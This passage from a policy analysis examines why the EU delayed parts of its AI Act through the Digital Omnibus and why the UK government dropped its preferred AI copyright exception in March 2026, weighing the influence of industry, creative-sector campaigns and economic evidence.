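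The timing supports this account. The Commission refused the company heads' request in July, before the standards deadline, and partly granted it in November, after the deadline had passed. Late standards also explain why the Commission delayed the high-risk rules but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, since those duties had a finished code of practice.

Late standards did not force the Commission to choose a delay. Companies can comply with the Act without them, though it is harder and more expensive. The Commission could have written temporary specifications itself, or kept the date and asked authorities not to fine companies that were making an effort. Instead, it chose the option easiest for businesses. Late standards also cannot explain the smaller changes, such as the one on registration, which the competitiveness agenda explains better. The staff document opens with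 von der Leyen's plan for Europe's competitiveness and cites Draghi's report as evidence that too many rules can harm it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also describes the omnibus as a response to Draghi, with a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25 percent for all businesses.

Companies may have influenced that agenda long before the call for evidence, since Draghi consulted many of them for his report. But many others shared his worries about European growth, and even without lobbyists he would have known that America had larger technology companies.

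National governments had their own reasons to want more time. Those that had not appointed authorities could not have enforced the rules properly in August 2026. Many also told the Commission that they lacked money and skilled staff. In October 2025 their leaders jointly asked the Commission for further simplification, including of digital laws, to ensure Europe's competitiveness. Any amendment needed the governments' approval, so their support probably mattered more than a company letter. Some may have taken their views from companies, as the French and German governments apparently did in 2023.

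The exemption for machinery is a possible example. The Commission's proposal amended the AI Act and a law on aviation safety, while the final regulation also amended the law on machinery, so legislators must have added the exemption after the proposal. DigitalEurope had complained in February 2026 that machinery manufacturers were struggling with overlapping requirements (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). The exemption also suited the many European countries that export machines. Manufacturers have not escaped regulation entirely, because the Commission can now write AI safety requirements into the machinery rules instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

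American pressure is another possible cause of the delay. The campaign group Liberties attributes the delay to intense lobbying by Big Tech and by the American, Danish and German governments. China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, reported in July 2025 that the US government had lobbied for a delay. At the time, the EU was negotiating tariffs with President Trump, whose officials often criticised European digital rules.

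American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen its digital laws, but it doesn't explain the choice of amendments well. If the US government had decided the outcome, the omnibus would probably have given more relief to developers of general-purpose models, since most of the largest are American. Instead, it delayed rules that European manufacturers, banks and employers also had to follow.

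The industry does not regard the omnibus as a victory. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that CCIA welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" action and a higher threshold for powerful models. DigitalEurope asked legislators to pass the delay quickly and discuss deeper reforms separately. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo agrees that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real."

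Other critics doubt that the omnibus serves its stated aim. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* says the Commission did not assess the package's effects comprehensively and relied on one-sided estimates of savings. It warns that looser rules could strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate many digital markets. In that case, the omnibus could make Europe less competitive.

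The duties that the company heads failed to pause are now in use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The high-risk rules will not apply in full until August 2028, so companies have nearly two more years to seek the deeper reforms that the omnibus left out. The Commission is already reviewing how its digital laws together affect Europe's competitiveness.

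## Did the argument change UK policy on AI and copyright?

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so companies in Britain have mostly argued about laws the government might pass. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train AI models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, partly to make Britain more competitive in AI. It stopped favouring this plan in March 2026, after musicians, publishers and others warned that it would damage the creative industry, which is much larger than the AI industry. Ministers had chosen a light approach to AI regulation in general before they opened a consultation.

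### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper setting out its proposals for regulating AI. It wanted existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields. The law firm Freshfields notes that the white paper dismissed a wide-ranging law like the EU's. The government then asked for views on implementing "a proportionate and pro-innovation framework", so respondents were commenting on an approach ministers had already chosen. They sent 409 written responses, and officials also held round tables and workshops.

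The government replied on February 6, 2024. It reported strong support for the five principles, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024). Many respondents also thought that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress. Deloitte's *The UK's framework for AI regulation* describes the approach as largely unchanged. Sanchez-Graells's *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation* also found "very little movement". The main additions were funding for regulators and an outline of possible future duties for developers of the most capable models.

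Donelan (2024), the technology secretary at the time, introduced the response with a forecast that Britain's AI market would exceed $1 trillion by 2035. Ministers would not legislate until they thought it absolutely necessary, a position the technology industry welcomed, according to Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws*. The final policy therefore matched what the industry wanted, but so had the white paper, and the consultation between the two changed little. Companies could have influenced the white paper in earlier meetings.

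### The delayed AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party won the election that July but had not introduced an AI bill by December 2026. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That summer the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay.

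Andy Burnham's new government then disbanded Kyle's old department. In July 2026 members of the House of Lords asked what this meant for AI strategy (Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026)). In October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go (Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026)). The same month it proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026)). By December its priority was an international agreement on AI regulation, which it hoped to pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

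On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC another reason for not passing a law, which was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials feared that a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, lose its early access to American systems. Reynolds was using Britain's dependence on foreign technology as a reason not to regulate the suppliers. He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

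MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they pointed out that developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily and could refuse to share a new model before release. They counted the lack of legal powers to demand access among ten gaps in Britain's framework. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, responded to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

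The UK government's March 2026 impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, contains some evidence that regulation drives AI developers away and some that it does not. Meta cancelled the release of a Llama model in the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. But officials had not seen developers withdraw models because of the EU's rules on disclosing training data. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would give up less by leaving.

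Fear of losing AI companies or their products probably contributed to the delay, since it appeared in both the 2025 reports and Reynolds's interview. Other causes included a change of government, a reorganisation and a bill that kept growing.

### Four options for copyright

The copyright consultation is a better test of the argument, because the government named a preferred option and later dropped it. British law generally requires permission to copy protected works for AI training in the UK. An exception for data mining, which means analysing works by computer, covers only non-commercial research. Developers can avoid these limits by training models in the United States, where they claim fair use allows the copying.

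The consultation ran from December 17, 2024 to February 25, 2025 and offered four options. The government preferred option 3, which resembled EU law. That option would have let companies train AI models on any work they could lawfully access, such as a public web page, unless the owner had reserved their rights in a form that software could read.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. The table combines the report's figures with those in DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), which cover only the online survey.

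| Option | All responses | Online survey only |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Leave the law as it is | 10% | 7% |
| 1: Require licences in all cases, with disclosure of training data | 81% | 88% |
| 2: Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | Lowest support; no figure given | 0.5% |
| 3: Allow data mining unless owners opt out, with disclosure of training data | 3% | 3% |

Many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law, which option 0 would have kept, and mainly wanted help enforcing it. Together the two options had 91 percent support, so a large majority of respondents opposed a new exception for AI companies.

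The two columns also imply that only about three in ten of the emails supported option 1, and about the same proportion supported option 0. The remaining senders didn't necessarily support an exception, because some emails did not name an option.

Most responses came from right holders and the creative industries, and more than 3,000 were based on templates that campaigners had distributed. The percentages therefore mainly show which side sent more responses, not what the British public thinks, and the same is true of the comments the White House received on its AI Action Plan. About 80 officials read the UK responses, because the government had promised that people would read every one without using AI. They found that most creative respondents wanted licences in all cases, while most technology respondents favoured option 2 or 3.

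### Investment against creative work

OpenAI supported a broad exception like option 2. In Britain, which was not close to leading the AI race, the company emphasised investment. It told the government that clear copyright rules would give AI businesses "the legal certainty necessary before investing billions of pounds". A few weeks later it told the White House that access to copyrighted data could decide the race with China.

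The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, also wanted option 2 and compared Britain with other countries "going for gold in the AI race". It said developers would train on British works abroad anyway, and that Britain would miss the economic benefit. Anthropic argued that the same option would improve AI safety, reduce bias and help companies develop models in Britain.

Other technology respondents accepted an opt-out. Google supported a modified option 3 alongside a separate exception for research. techUK, the industry's trade association, reported that some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive with the EU and other countries.

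Some AI developers opposed option 3 because they expected too many owners to opt out. OpenAI also worried that it would have to check its data again before each new training run. An exception with many opt-outs would not do much to attract developers to Britain if they already relied on fair use in America. The competitiveness argument was therefore stronger for option 2, which almost nobody supported, than for option 3, the government's compromise.

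Creative organisations argued that an exception would cost them potential licensing income. UK Music predicted losses of millions of pounds and also objected on principle that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Sony Music warned of "severe economic damage to the creative industries" and a smaller contribution to the British economy. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spent only 0.1 percent of their budgets on licensing, which suggests that they could pay much more.

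Some respondents rejected the choice between AI and the creative industries. The Financial Times wrote that AI developers and creative businesses needed each other, because payment for human work would encourage people to produce more of it. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation was already hurting the licensing market by making the law uncertain.

These are mostly arguments about prosperity at home, with little mention of foreign rivals. But the creative industries also accounted for 13 percent of Britain's services exports in 2023, so an official could defend copyright as a way to help Britain compete with other countries.

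### Which economic argument had better evidence?

The UK government valued the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £146 billion in 2024, and the AI sector's at about £12 billion. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because £62 billion of the creative industries' figure comes from software and computer services, which include many AI companies. Without that part, the creative industries contributed £84 billion, still about seven times as much as the AI sector.

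The size of an industry does not show how much a change in the law would increase or reduce it. Suppose an exception reduced the creative industries' £84 billion by 1 percent and increased the AI sector's £12 billion by 10 percent. The creative industries would lose £840 million a year and the AI sector would gain £1.2 billion. If the AI sector grew by only 5 percent, the country would lose £240 million a year overall. The government had too little evidence to estimate either percentage, so it did not put a value on any of the four options.

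Its evidence supported part of the developers' case. Officials concluded that existing law effectively prevented companies from training large general-purpose models in Britain, and they knew of no frontier training in British data centres. UK-based companies developed about 11 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3 percent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. But energy costs and a shortage of computing power could also explain the decline.

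Changing the law might not have brought AI training to Britain. In one survey, about a third of British AI startups were considering moving abroad. More than 25 percent gave funding or access to a larger market as a reason, while just over 10 percent mentioned regulation, which includes much more than copyright. The UK government accepted that option 3 might not be decisive for many companies choosing where to train their models.

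In September 2025 Microsoft announced plans to invest about £22 billion in Britain and Google about £5 billion, although copyright law had not changed. These plans show that a country can attract a great deal of AI investment without a copyright exception. They do not disprove OpenAI's argument about training, because companies can use data centres to run models they have trained elsewhere.

The largest figure in favour of reform was an estimate that wider use of AI might add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030. However, only about 1 percent of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright-related legal risks were delaying or preventing their use of AI. Copyright may matter more to startups that adapt existing models for British customers, since they have fewer resources for training abroad. Officials said they needed more evidence on this.

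### What the government decided

On March 18, 2026, the government announced that it no longer preferred option 3. It also declined to pursue option 2 for the time being, and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that a change would meet its objectives. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called this a "pause and reset". Another firm, Osborne Clarke, noted that all the options remained on the table.

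Neither side got the new law it wanted.

| Request | Main supporters | Decision in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A broad exception without an opt-out | OpenAI, Anthropic, Startup Coalition | Not pursued for now |
| An exception with an opt-out | Google, some techUK members | No longer preferred |
| A narrower exception, for example for research | Some academics, libraries and life sciences companies | Still under consideration |
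| A legal duty to disclose training data | Creative industries | No law; work on best practice |
| British copyright rules for models trained abroad | Some right holders | Not adopted for now |
| Continued need for licences under existing law | Creative industries | Kept |

The fifth request failed partly because of a competitiveness argument. The government feared that if developers had to license everything they had trained on abroad, they would delay their models or withdraw them from Britain, which would hurt startups that build products on those models. Reynolds made much the same argument about safety rules nine months later. The argument helped protect companies from a stricter law, but it was not strong enough to win them an exception.

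Progress has been slow since March. In August the government told petitioners that it would examine best practice on disclosure as part of a wider review, according to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee responsible for culture, wrote to a minister asking who was now in charge of AI and copyright (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). She also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on AI copies of people's voices and faces.

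### Why did the government change its mind?

Ministers faced the consultation responses, a revolt in the House of Lords and a public campaign within a few months. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest on the day the consultation closed. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the best-known critics, and IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) links Britain's decision to their campaign.

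The Lords used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data, to press the government on AI and copyright. In May 2025 they voted 272 to 125 for an amendment by Beeban Kidron, a film director, that would have made AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. The House of Commons removed it, and the Lords passed new versions several times before accepting a compromise that required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI (the law firm Wiggin, *AI and Copyright*). The Act passed on June 19 and gave ministers nine months to publish both (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

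The votes clearly caused the government to publish the two documents. Their role in ending option 3 is less certain, because the amendment was about disclosure and would not have banned an exception. But officials had to say publicly in the impact assessment how little they knew about the benefits of reform, which made option 3 harder to defend.

The government gave three reasons for its decision: strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. The first is believable, because respondents had explained, for example, how hard it would be for a musician to reserve rights in every copy of a song on the internet, and had shown that the compromise did not satisfy many of the AI developers it was meant to help. But 81 percent of responses supported option 1, which the government did not adopt either, so the number of responses alone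 did not decide the outcome.

The consultation responses were also partly a result of the campaign. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the overwhelming support for option 1 as a sign of the campaign's success. Organisations distributed the templates while famous musicians drew attention to the issue, and some of the same people lobbied the Lords, so nobody can reliably separate the effects of these activities.

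The timing suggests political pressure mattered before the impact assessment did. In June 2025, nine months before officials published the assessment, Kyle was already saying he regretted naming a preferred option at the start. Liz Kendall replaced him that September, which may have made it easier to change course. In UK Parliament's *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kendall gave equal prominence to keeping Britain at the cutting edge of technology and supporting its creative industries. The weak evidence for option 3 then gave the government a reason to retreat from it officially.

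The creative industries' economic argument probably made that retreat easier. If they had talked only about fairness to artists, ministers could have presented the decision as a choice between fairness and growth. But both sides promised growth, and the government could not show which would produce more. It therefore left the law alone, which suited copyright owners because British law already required licences. The same deadlock suits developers in the United States, who rely on fair use. A competing economic argument may be most effective in defending an existing law, as it did much less for the creative industries when they asked for a new law on disclosure.

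The courts could still change the legal position in Britain. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by supplying an image model trained abroad, because the model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If it wins, copyright owners could gain some of the protection against foreign-trained models that the government declined to give them.
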